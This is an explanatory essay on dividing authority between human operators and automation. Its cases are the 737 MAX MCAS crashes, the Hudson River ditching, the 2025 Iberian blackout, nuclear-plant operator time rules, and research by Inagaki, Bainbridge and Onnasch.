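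Boeing's claim that there was no benefit is harder to accept. Inagaki describes the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilots responded to the ground warning immediately and applied full thrust. But they had earlier extended the speed brakes, panels on the wings that slow an aircraft, and forgot to retract them. Inagaki argues that retracting them automatically could have prevented the crash. This would hardly have challenged the pilots' authority, since nobody wants full thrust and speed brakes together.

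### MCAS and the pilots who were meant to stop it

Five weeks after Aviation Today published Boeing's view, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea while its pilots tried to counteract an automatic system. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. When the angle between the wings and the oncoming air became too large, MCAS moved the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

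The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation board, describes how MCAS worked. The software acted only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. It relied on a reading from one sensor, though the aircraft had two. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

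On Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds, and the crew trimmed it back up. Five seconds later MCAS pushed again. The crew then extended the flaps, which keeps MCAS off, but retracted them almost two minutes later. Over the next six minutes MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, or at least once every 18 seconds on average. The crew countered each push, but the last few only in part. All 189 people on board died.

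On the previous flight, a different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault and landed safely. After several pushes they noticed the pattern, and the captain turned off the electric trim with two cutout switches. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he switched it off again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, on 10 March 2019, also used the switches to turn off the electric trim. By then the aircraft was trimmed nose-down, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact the electric trim was working again, which suggests that someone had turned it back on, perhaps to get the nose up. Five seconds after two short nose-up inputs, MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

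Boeing had considered a false activation of MCAS and assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would easily recognise the movement, take "immediate action" to relieve the forces on the controls, and follow a memorised procedure if the movement continued. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves American aircraft. Boeing therefore classified the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", and this classification determined how strict the safety requirements were.

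The NTSB report does not define "immediate" in seconds. In 2020 a US House of Representatives committee reported that federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. One Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic.

Boeing's simulator tests also made the problem too easy to understand. The engineers moved the stabilizer as MCAS would but did not simulate the faulty sensor that triggered it. In the real flights, that fault also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn that the wings are about to lose lift, and warnings that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed. The airline crews therefore had to explain four or five strange things at once instead of the one that the test pilots faced.

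The crews used little of their time budget noticing that something was wrong, but they had trouble understanding what it was. The crew of Flight 610 had several minutes in all, yet the repeated pushes kept interrupting any attempt to work out the cause.

The previous Lion Air flight is the best evidence for Boeing's side, because it shows that an airline crew could find the cause and stop it. But that crew did so only after the system had pushed the nose down several times, and the NTSB found that the responses on all three flights differed from one another and from Boeing's assumptions. An airliner's design has to work for ordinary crews on bad days. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design Says NTSB* (2019) reports that Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, described a gap between the assumptions and the crews' real experience.

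The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked for better ways to check assumptions about how pilots respond to failures, including the effect of several alerts at once, and for cockpit tools that show pilots which failure matters most. These measures address the understanding term. Boeing's redesign went further and reduced the need for a quick response, because MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off when they disagree.

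Inagaki had described a similar struggle long before. At Nagoya, Japan, in 1994, the pilot of an Airbus accidentally ordered the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb, then tried to land anyway without properly cancelling the order. The autopilot treated the pilot's pushing as a disturbance, like a gust of wind, and pulled harder against it as the pilot pushed harder.

### Thirty-five seconds over New York

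On US Airways flight 1549 the trouble was obvious, but nobody had a plan for it. On 15 January 2009 the Airbus A320 hit a flock of geese at about 2,800 feet, shortly after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport, and lost nearly all thrust in both engines. About three and a half minutes later, Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed it on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived.

The crew's checklist for the loss of both engines was written for a failure at cruising height, where an aircraft can glide for many minutes. The first officer got through about a third of it. Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, almost at once, without waiting to reach that item on the list. This kept the aircraft's electrical power and flight computers working. Near the water, the computers prevented him from raising the nose far enough to stall the wings.

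The NTSB later tested whether the aircraft could have reached a runway. Pilots in a simulator started just before the engines failed and, in most runs, turned towards an airport immediately. The NTSB's 2010 accident report gives these results for the usable runs:

| Destination | Delay before turning | Successful landings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LaGuardia, runway 13 | None | 5 of 7 |
| LaGuardia, runway 22 | None | 2 of 6 |
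| Teterboro, runway 19 | None | 1 of 2 |
| LaGuardia, runway 13 | 35 seconds | 0 of 1 |

In the simulator, 8 of the 15 immediate returns succeeded, but the pilots knew beforehand what would happen and what to do. They had almost nothing left to notice, understand or decide, so they spent the first few seconds turning. The real crew had to work out that both engines had failed, try to restart them and compare places to land while losing height.

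A single failed run is very little evidence about the exact effect of a 35-second delay. The result is still plausible, because the delay used up about a sixth of the glide and pilots with no delay missed the runway nearly half the time. The runs do not show how long the pilots could have waited and still reached a runway. A five-second delay might have made little difference on the best runway but put the others out of reach.

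A better-than-even chance of reaching LaGuardia would not by itself have justified turning back, because an aircraft that falls short of a runway in New York may come down on houses, and turning towards the airport soon puts the river out of reach. About a minute after the birds hit, Sullenberger told the controller that he might end up in the Hudson. The NTSB concluded that ditching offered the best chance of survival.

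The simulations compared people with other people, so they do not show that human intuition beat computers. A computer could have worked out within a second which runways were in gliding range, and displaying them might have saved much of the time the crew needed to decide. The display would have helped less with weighing a fair chance of reaching a runway against a river landing that few airline crews had ever attempted.

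### When a machine should act by itself

Auto GCAS and MCAS both took control from pilots, so the amount of automation can't explain why one saved lives and the other cost them. A simple rule captures much of the difference. At the last useful moment, a machine should act without the person when

**p × L > (1 − p) × c**

Here p is the probability that the danger is real, L is the loss if it is real and nothing is done, and c is the loss from a needless action. The left side is the expected loss from doing nothing. The right side is the expected loss from acting, assuming that acting on a real danger prevents L and causes no other loss. Rearranged, the rule is to act when p is greater than c ÷ (L + c).

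Suppose ignoring a real danger causes a loss of 100 and acting needlessly causes a loss of 20, so the machine should act when p, the probability that the danger is real, is above 1 in 6. The danger occurs on 10 flights in 100,000, and the sensor always detects it. The sensor also gives a false alarm on 1 flight in 1,000, or 100 in 100,000. Only 10 of the 110 alarms are real, so p after an alarm is about 0.09. Doing nothing then has an expected loss of 9, and acting has an expected loss of 18. The machine should therefore not act on an alarm, even though its sensor is right on 99.9% of flights.

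Suppose that the machine acts only if two such sensors agree. If they fail independently, both give a false alarm on only one flight in a million, or 0.1 in 100,000. Then p rises to 0.99, and the expected losses are 99 for doing nothing and 0.2 for acting, so the machine should act. This improvement depends on the sensors failing independently, but on Air France 447, ice affected several sensors at the same time.

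The loss from a needless action matters just as much. If it were 1 instead of 20, the machine should act even on the single sensor, since the expected loss would be 9 for doing nothing and 0.9 for acting. A needless climb by an F-16 usually does little more than spoil a manoeuvre and reduce the pilot's trust. A needless push towards the ground shortly after take-off can cause a crash, and MCAS repeated the push every time the pilots corrected it. Such a system needs a much higher p before it acts, and therefore much better information.

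The rule also explains why the computer waits. Imagine 100 steep dives in which 98 pilots will pull out in good time and 2 have passed out. Five seconds before the last useful moment, all 100 dives look alike, so p is 0.02. With the losses from the first example, acting then has an expected loss of nearly 20, and waiting has an expected loss of 2. By the last moment the 98 have pulled out and only the 2 are left, so p is close to 1. p rises because of what the pilots did, not because of a better sensor reading.

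The rule doesn't account for how well the person would do in the time left, so it suits only cases where the person can no longer help. Parasuraman and Byrne (2002) describe two analyses that apply similar reasoning to the general question of whether a person or a machine should be in control. Sheridan and Parasuraman compared the accuracy of their decisions. Inagaki's related analysis added the time window, so that the machine should have control when a person can't respond effectively within it.

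The rule would have been little use on flight 1549. It is for weighing a prepared action, and the aircraft had none for losing its engines over a city. Estimating L would have meant comparing several bad landings.

### Inagaki's take-off problem

Inagaki analyses an engine failure during the take-off run, when the pilots must either stop on the runway or take off on the remaining engine. The official rule is that they should stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1, and otherwise take off and return for an emergency landing. V1 depends on factors such as the aircraft's weight and the length of the runway.

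This simple rule is hard to apply on the runway, where pilots have only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide, and pull back the throttles. At 150 knots, a typical V1 for an airliner, an aircraft covers 77 metres every second. The alert may also be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can feel like an engine failure.

Inagaki built these possibilities into a mathematical model. The sensor can give a false alert, the pilot can misread the situation or hesitate, and wrong or late decisions have costs that depend on the circumstances. He then compared the expected loss under different arrangements once an alert has sounded. Neither a permanent human authority nor a permanent computer authority came out best:

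- Far below V1, the pilot should decide.
- Almost at V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate.
- In between, the better choice depends on the situation.

A hypothetical example with 100 alerts, 20 of them false, shows how the answer can change within seconds. The computer stops the aircraft on every alert. The pilot recognises half of the false alerts but hesitates too long in 10 of the real failures.

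| | Far below V1 | Almost at V1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of each needless stop | 1 | 3 |
| Cost of each late stop | 0 | 50 |
| Total cost if the computer decides | 20 × 1 = 20 | 20 × 3 = 60 |
| Total cost if the pilot decides | 10 × 1 + 10 × 0 = 10 | 10 × 3 + 10 × 50 = 530 |

The pilot's judgement is equally good in both columns. Far below V1, there is plenty of runway left, so hesitation does no harm and the pilot's ability to spot a false alert is useful. The aircraft can run off the end of the runway if the pilot hesitates that long near V1.

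This conflicts with many cockpit designers' principle that a human must always have the final authority. The principle is reasonable because computers fail and the pilots answer for the flight. Inagaki accepts this but doubts that the principle is best at every moment. He cites the engineer William Rouse's argument that people need help most when they are busiest, which is also when they have little attention left to ask the machine for it. Laboratory results are mixed. In one study, people did better when they decided when to turn the automation on, while another suggested that the computer should decide if the workload can jump suddenly.

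A less drastic remedy is a better display. An "engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to work out which applies when there is little time to decide. Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, tested a display that told people "Go" or "Abort", which left them little to interpret. They did better with it than with the conventional message. But Inagaki reports that decisions were still less accurate with this display than when authority passed between pilot and computer.

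Such an arrangement gives the computer authority as time runs out, whereas an automated car that asks its driver to take over gives authority to the human. It also brings a new risk, because the pilot has to know who is in charge at each speed. If the boundary depends on several conditions, the pilot may think that one of them holds when the computer has detected another. A pilot who expects to make the decision may then, for example, start to take off just as the computer starts to brake. A fixed speed for the change of authority would be easier to remember, though it would sometimes leave the decision to the pilot when the computer should make it, or the reverse.

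## The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Unlike the pilots in Inagaki's take-off problem, who share authority with one computer, the operators of a national electricity grid share it with protective devices at power stations across the country, whose settings the stations' owners choose. On 28 April 2025 these devices disconnected one group of Spanish plants after another to protect them from high voltage. At 12:33 more than 50 million people across mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. A panel of 49 experts describes it as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years, and the first caused by overvoltage, in the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

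Control room operators had three very different jobs that day. For half an hour they dealt with oscillations and had time to follow a prepared procedure. The grid then collapsed in about 90 seconds, which left them almost no time to act. Restarting it took up to 16 hours.

### Voltage and reactive power

Voltage is roughly the electrical equivalent of water pressure. Too much damages equipment, so power stations have relays, automatic switches that disconnect ("trip") the plant above a set voltage. Voltage varies across a grid and depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between generators and the electric and magnetic fields of equipment without doing useful work. A surplus of reactive power raises the voltage, and something has to absorb the surplus to bring the voltage down.

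Power lines both produce and absorb reactive power. The amount they produce hardly changes with the load, but the amount they absorb grows with the square of the current. Suppose a heavily loaded line produces 60 units and absorbs 80, removing 20 from the grid. If the current halves, the line absorbs only 20 and adds 40 to the grid. Surplus reactive power raises voltage, so voltage can get too high when lines are lightly loaded.

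Spanish operators manually connected and disconnected shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. Conventional power stations can also absorb reactive power, and can vary the amount as the voltage changes. Spanish wind and solar plants mostly ran at a fixed power factor, as the rules then required, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage.

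### Half an hour of oscillations

In an oscillation, power swings back and forth between parts of a grid. The first oscillation that day began at 12:03 and lasted about five minutes, with a swing every 1.6 seconds. The panel traced it to the electronic converters that connect some plants in southern Spain to the grid. In the second, from 12:19 to 12:22, power swung between large areas of Europe every five seconds.

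*Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) outlines the protocol that Spanish and French operators shared for such oscillations. The operators reduced Spain's exports to France and set the direct-current link between the two countries to carry a constant amount of power. They also connected 11 more lines in Spain, according to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026). Both oscillations died down after these steps.

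The same measures raised the voltage. Lower exports reduced the load on the lines, and each extra line added reactive power. The operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors because the voltage had dropped during the oscillations.

It is hard to fault the operators for this. They had minutes rather than seconds to act, a tested set of actions and a clear result. But the task had two competing goals, and the protocol dealt mainly with one. By 12:32 the voltages had settled below 420 kilovolts (kV), within the limits. The operators could have connected more reactors in the ten minutes or so after the second oscillation, but they had little reason to while the readings were normal, and a third oscillation might have pulled the voltage down again.

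### Ninety seconds

From 12:32:00, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW. Because they ran at a fixed power factor, they also absorbed less reactive power. *The Iberian Blackout* (Alalem Albustami and Taha, 2025) estimates this reduction at about 100 MVAr. Small wind and solar units, some of them on rooftops, also reduced output or disconnected. The voltage rose and the trips began.

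| Time | What happened | Generation lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada tripped | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz tripped | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces began to trip | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco were off | |
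| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stopped | |

Each trip made the next more likely. The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 MVAr of reactive power. When they disconnected, that reactive power stayed on the grid and raised the voltage at other plants. The second trip came 19 seconds after the first, and the third came one second after that.

The Granada trip was also hard to foresee from a control room. The voltage on the transmission side of the transformer was 417.9 kV, below Spain's upper limit of 435 kV, but plant relays often measure the voltage on the other side, which operators don't normally monitor. Elsewhere, some plants only had to stay connected up to 435 kV, the highest voltage at which the grid was allowed to run, so the margin was thin by design.

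At 12:32 the operators had about 58% of the Spanish shunt reactors' capacity connected. They could not connect the rest in time because someone had to decide to switch them and then do it by hand. The panel concluded that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. *The Race between Protection and Control* (Alalem Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha, 2026) uses an assumed 30 seconds for switching a reactor by hand in its simulations. On that assumption, an operator who had started at the first trip would have finished at 12:33:27, three seconds after the last link to France was lost. An operator who knew at 12:32:00 what was coming could have done something useful, but nobody knew, and when the first clear sign appeared there was too little time left.

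### What faster switching could have done

The panel recommended that grid operators control shunt reactors automatically. This is sensible because the task is well structured. The goal is to keep voltage within a known range, and connecting a reactor reliably lowers the voltage, so human judgement adds little in 30 seconds.

Switching the reactors automatically might not have been enough, though. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, argued that the reactors worked correctly but could not replace generators that adjust continuously. Simulations by Alalem Albustami and Taha partly support this. They tested several kinds of control against the worst events in two model grids, one of which represents Great Britain's. Fast automatic reactors alone could not prevent further trips in either grid. The power plants could prevent them by absorbing more reactive power, using only about 3 to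 5% of their spare capacity. Neither model represents Spain, but the panel's simulations also indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

Some events are too fast even for automatic controls. In another model grid, a sudden loss of demand pushed the voltage at one plant past its relay's limit within 5 milliseconds, while the fastest control needed 20 milliseconds to begin acting. If the relay trips immediately, only measures taken beforehand can help, such as running the grid at a lower voltage or adding a delay to the relay.

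A short delay before relays trip can prevent disconnections if automatic controls respond in time. Alalem Albustami and colleagues simulated 108 dangerous events with relays that wait at least 0.16 seconds before tripping. Without any response there were 1,363 trips. With suitable automatic responses there were none in the two seconds they examined, provided the relays reset as soon as the voltage fell back. Some Spanish plants had relays with no delay, and others had limits below the required ones. If the reactors had been automated but those relays left unchanged, the relays could still have tripped before the reactors responded.

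### Defence plans for falling frequency

Spain and Portugal had automatic defences against a collapse, and these worked as designed. They monitor the grid's frequency, which falls when generation can't keep up with demand. When it falls far enough, they disconnect pumps and then customers until generation and demand balance again.

On 28 April the frequency fell because so many plants had tripped on high voltage. Disconnecting customers does not remove the surplus reactive power, and can add to it because the lines then carry less power. The panel found that the plans met their requirements but were still "not sufficiently equipped" for a fast collapse of this kind.

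Greater speed would not have helped in the blackout. Automation removes the delay between a signal and a response, but people have to choose both beforehand. Nobody had designed the defence plans for this kind of event, although every device in them worked. Even the European scale for classifying incidents was suited to slower events. It counts high voltage as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds, and in Spain the voltage stayed above 110% of the nominal level for 16 seconds, according to a passage of the final report reproduced by gruizlegal (2026) in *Informe final sobre el apagón*.

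Automation did very well where engineers had planned for the event. The lines to France disconnected within seconds once Spain fell out of step, faster than a group of people could have made the decision, and most of Europe noticed nothing. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* lists the disconnection among the things that went right.

The change to the direct-current link turned out less well. The operators had set the link to constant power to calm the oscillations, and it stayed in that mode after the oscillations had ended. It was therefore still exporting at 12:33:21, when Spain was severely short of generation.

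The panel wants new defence plans that detect fast changes in voltage, and load shedding that takes account of local solar power. A scheme designed before rooftop solar would disconnect a district that uses 50 MW at midday even if its roofs were producing 60 MW. This would remove 10 MW from the grid when it was already short of power.

### Restarting the grid

Most power stations need electricity to start, so after a total blackout operators have to begin with the few that don't, which is called a black start. These stations supply small "islands" of customers. Operators then add plants and customers bit by bit, keeping generation and demand equal, until they can join the islands. Spain also took power from France and Morocco. Portugal began with two power stations of its own and later got help from Spain.

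By 15:30 Spain had eight islands running, according to Power Peak Digest. Attempts in Galicia, East Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia failed, and operators had to bring power in from neighbouring areas. Portugal's transmission grid was fully back at 00:22 Spanish time and Spain's at about 04:00. By 07:00 Spain was meeting 99.95% of demand, according to FAU (2025).

Operators had recovery plans, but some of the power stations in them were unavailable on the day, so they had to use others. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reports that the regulator, the CNMC, considered the recovery "swift and effective" but found that nobody had comprehensively tested the process. Some black-start units were hard to start. Telephone lines failed at local distribution companies and power stations, though the national operators'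 systems kept working.

This work is harder to automate than switching a reactor. The information was poor, since operators could not see much of the rooftop solar and sometimes could not reach the people at the other end. The islands were also fragile. If 20 MW of rooftop solar reconnects by itself, it is a tenth of the total on a 200 MW island, but it hardly matters on a grid supplying 25,638 MW, the Spanish demand lost in the blackout according to Digital Substation. When a station in the plan was unavailable, somebody had to find a substitute, call its staff and reorder every step that depended on it.

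While restoring power, operators also had time to recover from failed attempts. A failed start in Galicia delayed them, but they could then try another route, whereas there were no second attempts in the 90 seconds before the blackout.

Nobody tried restarting the grid with software alone, so this evidence doesn't show that people did it better. Software would also have had to cope with dead telephones and stations that would not start. Parts of the job could be automated further, and the panel wants clear rules for when solar plants may reconnect. Its other recommendations are mostly about preparing people: realistic black-start tests and joint training at least every three years, and communications that keep working for 24 hours without public networks.

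### "Red Eléctrica did not fail"

The panel did not assign legal responsibility, and almost everyone involved has found something in its report to support their position. Red Eléctrica (2026) announced on the day of publication that it "did not fail". It pointed to conventional power stations that absorbed too little reactive power and to at least nine incorrect disconnections of generation, whereas grids are designed to survive the loss of any one element (the N-1 standard).

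The complaint about the power stations is well founded, since the panel found that several large ones met their reactive-power targets less than 75% of the time. The N-9 argument is weaker because the same rising voltage reached all the plants, so the nine failures were not independent. Ice similarly affected several sensors at once on Air France 447. Red Eléctrica's summary of the causes also leaves out the manually operated reactors, which the panel included.

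The large electricity companies blame Red Eléctrica. Marina Serrano, who heads their association, said that it had ignored repeated warnings and had run the grid that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation, which comes from power stations with large rotating generators, according to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026). El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reports that the regulator has calculated the first fines, which are for minor infringements. The regulator also opened cases it classed as very serious, including ones against Red Eléctrica's parent company and the utility Iberdrola.

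The renewable industry welcomed a remark by ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, that the problem was voltage control and not renewables, and Global Renewables Alliance's *Joint Statement* (2026) quotes it. In the statement, which PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) reported, industry associations said that solar plants and batteries can make grids more stable under the right rules. They noted that on 17 March 2026 Spain had finished introducing a rule that lets renewable plants help control voltage.

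The industry is right that its plants followed the rules when they ran at a fixed power factor, but the relays that tripped below the required voltage are harder to excuse. The new rule matters more than the dispute over blame because it changes what thousands of machines do in the second when no operator can help.

### Perrow's two properties

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of such accidents after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in systems with both complex interaction and tight coupling. Complex interaction means that failures combine in ways that nobody expected and that people can't immediately see or understand. Tight coupling means that one part quickly affects the next, with little slack and few chances to stop or substitute something else. Perrow's *Accidents, Normal*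 contrasts complex systems with an assembly line, where a failure in the middle has no such unexpected effects elsewhere.

The 90 seconds are an almost perfect example of tight coupling, but a grid's coupling can change. That morning, operators could replace one power station with another, and during the restoration one island could fail while others kept running. The grid became tightly coupled when its plants were running close to the voltage at which they would trip.

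Complex interaction also fits fairly well. A measure to damp oscillations raised the voltage, changes in output to meet new schedules also changed reactive power, and relays that protected individual plants endangered the others. Alalem Albustami and Taha conclude that the exact sequence would have been hard to predict. They think the mechanism was easier to predict, because the narrow margins, the slow reactors and the power stations that missed their targets were all visible beforehand. The panel also found the causes remarkably similar to those of a 2024 incident in southeast Europe.

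The weak point in Perrow's argument is the claim that such accidents are inevitable. Better relay settings and more reactive power in reserve would probably have prevented this blackout, and both are possible with existing technology. Perrow could reply that every fix adds another automatic part that may interact with the rest. For example, plants that all respond to the same voltage could overcorrect together.

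Software can look for some of these interactions in advance. Alalem Albustami and Taha built a program that checks whether a single event could set off a cascade and tested it on a 2,000-node model grid under conditions like Spain's. It flagged the drop in renewable output as dangerous before it happened, along with 45 of 73 other events, 33 of which caused further trips in detailed simulations. These warnings would have given an operator good reason to lower the voltage in time, though there were too many to show which event to expect. They developed the program after the blackout, when they knew what to look for, and it checks only the events that someone has listed.

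## Operators in nuclear control rooms

Designers of nuclear power stations have to set aside time for operators to think before construction starts, which nobody had done for the operators in Spain when the voltage rose. The designers estimate how long a crew would need to deal with each kind of accident. If the plant would reach a dangerous state sooner than that, a machine has to respond instead.

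### Minutes for each action

The US standard for this is ANSI/ANS-58.8. Its 1994 edition specified how much time a plant's design must allow before a safety analysis can count on an operator's action, according to GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards. Actions that had to happen sooner needed automation. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, list the minutes, where n is the number of separate manipulations, such as closing a valve:

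| How often a reactor has such an event | Diagnosis | Action | Total if n = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least once in 10 years | 5 | 1 + n | 7 |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | 10 | 3 + n | 14 |
| Once in 100 to 1,000,000 years | 20 | 5 + n | 26 |

The figures come from simulator measurements in 1984. Rarer events get more time, which is sensible because crews have less experience of them.

Suppose an event from the middle row requires an operator to close two valves and start two pumps. The standard allows 10 + 3 + 4 = 17 minutes. If a cooling tank would run dry after 15 minutes, the designer can't leave the job to the operator. The designer can automate the job, or keep it manual and fit a tank that lasts 20 minutes.

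GlobalSpec notes that these times are design minimums, not targets for procedures or training. An operator who is ready after 4 minutes therefore doesn't have to wait. The current edition, listed as the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), covers how to calculate, validate and track such times.

### The first 30 minutes

Several countries use the simpler rule that a plant should need no operator action in the first 30 minutes of an accident. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's nuclear regulator, says that safety systems should start automatically for any fault that needs a response within 30 minutes. Western European regulators have agreed on a similar rule for existing reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests allowing 30 minutes before operators need to act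 in the control room and 60 minutes before they need to act elsewhere in the plant.

During the half hour, the machines do everything that safety depends on. They detect the fault and start the safety systems, which must have enough capacity, such as enough cooling water, to work unaided. The crew works out what has happened and plans what to do next.

Operators can start a safety system before the automatic signal does, or try to restore one that has failed, but the design should prevent them from switching off or weakening a system that is responding correctly. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators cut back the emergency cooling minutes after it had started automatically, because they misunderstood the state of the reactor.

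The 30-minute figure rests on the idea that people make the most mistakes just after an accident begins, when they are under stress and facing many alarms they can't yet explain. ONR acknowledges that the figure doesn't come from a study of how long crews need. Regulators also count the time from different moments. If the control room gets its first indication 5 minutes after a fault begins, the crew has 30 minutes from then under the British rule and 25 under the western European one.

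ONR still expects designers to estimate how long a crew actually needs to understand a fault and plan a response. If the crew needs 12 minutes, the analysis can't count on any action before minute 30, and the other 18 minutes are a margin. If the crew needs 40 minutes, the analysis has to use 40. The crew must then finish acting while the safety system can still bring the plant to a safe state.

The rule has exceptions. A crane driver who gets a clear alarm and only has to stop the crane may need much less than 30 minutes. Older plants can justify faster actions case by case, and the rule doesn't cover accidents more severe than those the plant was designed for.

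*Item B-17*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives a rough estimate of the benefit of automating early actions. In 1982 NRC staff assumed that trained operators would fail once in 100 demands in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later on, and that automatic controls would fail once in 10,000. Over 10,000 demands, automation would therefore prevent 99 failures early on but only 9 later. The staff called the uncertainties in their analysis very large. In 2000 the NRC closed the issue without new requirements because it considered that better training, simulators and emergency procedures had dealt with the problem. The new procedures start from symptoms, so a crew can respond to instrument readings before identifying the cause.

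Assuming that operators wait 30 minutes can also make a calculated accident worse and use up safety margin. Lee and colleagues, who work for a Korean company that designs nuclear plants, give the example of a break in the pipe that drains coolant from the reactor for treatment. Korean analyses assume that the leak runs for 30 minutes before anyone stops it. The 1994 standard would allow the operator to act after 7 minutes, because the Korean plants class the break as a fairly frequent event. The American design they are based on classes it as rarer, and there the NRC accepted 10 minutes, which is less than the 14 in the table. The time allowed can therefore depend as much on the event's category as on anything about the operators.

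### Bainbridge's ironies

Thirty minutes are useful only to a crew that can understand the plant. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied people running industrial processes, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation gradually takes this ability away.

The argument is that designers regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but can automate only the tasks they know how to automate. Operators are left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks", mainly monitoring the automation and taking over when it can't handle a situation.

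Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After years of only monitoring, the experienced operator may control the process like a beginner again, and then have trouble telling whether a fault or their own corrections are making it swing. Operators also need more skill than usual when they take over, because something has usually gone wrong.

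Operators also forget how a plant behaves unless they often use that knowledge and see the results, and classroom teaching alone is a poor substitute. Bainbridge noted in 1983 that many of the people monitoring automated plants had previously run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills.

An operator who takes over also needs to know what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to step in suddenly has had no time to prepare and must decide with very little information.

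Monitoring an automated system is also hard because operators' attention fades within about half an hour. An alarm therefore has to detect rare events, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automation can also hide a developing fault. A controller might compensate for a growing leak by opening a valve a little further each hour. The water level stays normal until the valve is fully open, and then it drops.

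Bainbridge's remedies depend on how much time there is to respond. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic, and if that is impossible and the consequences are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. For slower failures, well-rehearsed actions can give operators more time. To stay in practice, operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or use a simulator. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, operators should practise general ways of solving problems as well as set responses. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most reliable automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice at work.

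The 30-minute rule deals well with this argument's concern about haste, but it can't replace daily experience, and it gives the crew even less to do by hand. Simulators are a better answer to the loss of skill, at least for faults that someone has anticipated. Bainbridge's paper drew on scattered studies and a good deal of reasoning, so it did not establish how large the effect is. The size of the effect is now also in question for doctors who work with AI.

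### Eighteen experiments on the lumberjack effect

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis of a related idea, which they called the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. The idea is that as a machine takes over more of a job, routine performance should improve, but performance when the machine fails should get worse.

They combined 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the experiments reported how large their effects were, so the team ranked the conditions and used a measure called Kendall's tau. If no conditions are tied,

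**tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs**

An experiment with three versions of a machine has three pairs to compare. If the more automated version does better in two pairs and worse in one, tau is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or about 0.33. Tau is +1 if the more automated version does better in every pair and −1 if it does worse in every pair.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
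| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Situation awareness means knowing what state the system is in and what it is likely to do next. The benefit for routine performance is the best-supported result. The fall in workload narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and workload clearly rose in two of the 12 experiments.

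Tau measures only the direction and consistency of an effect. An experiment in which automation saves one second can have the same tau as one in which it saves an hour, so a designer can't use these figures to estimate how much worse a crew would do after a breakdown.

The trade-off looked strongest where machines went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that included this change, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and her colleagues concluded that people who may have to take over should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions. They found no medium degree of automation that avoided the trade-off altogether.

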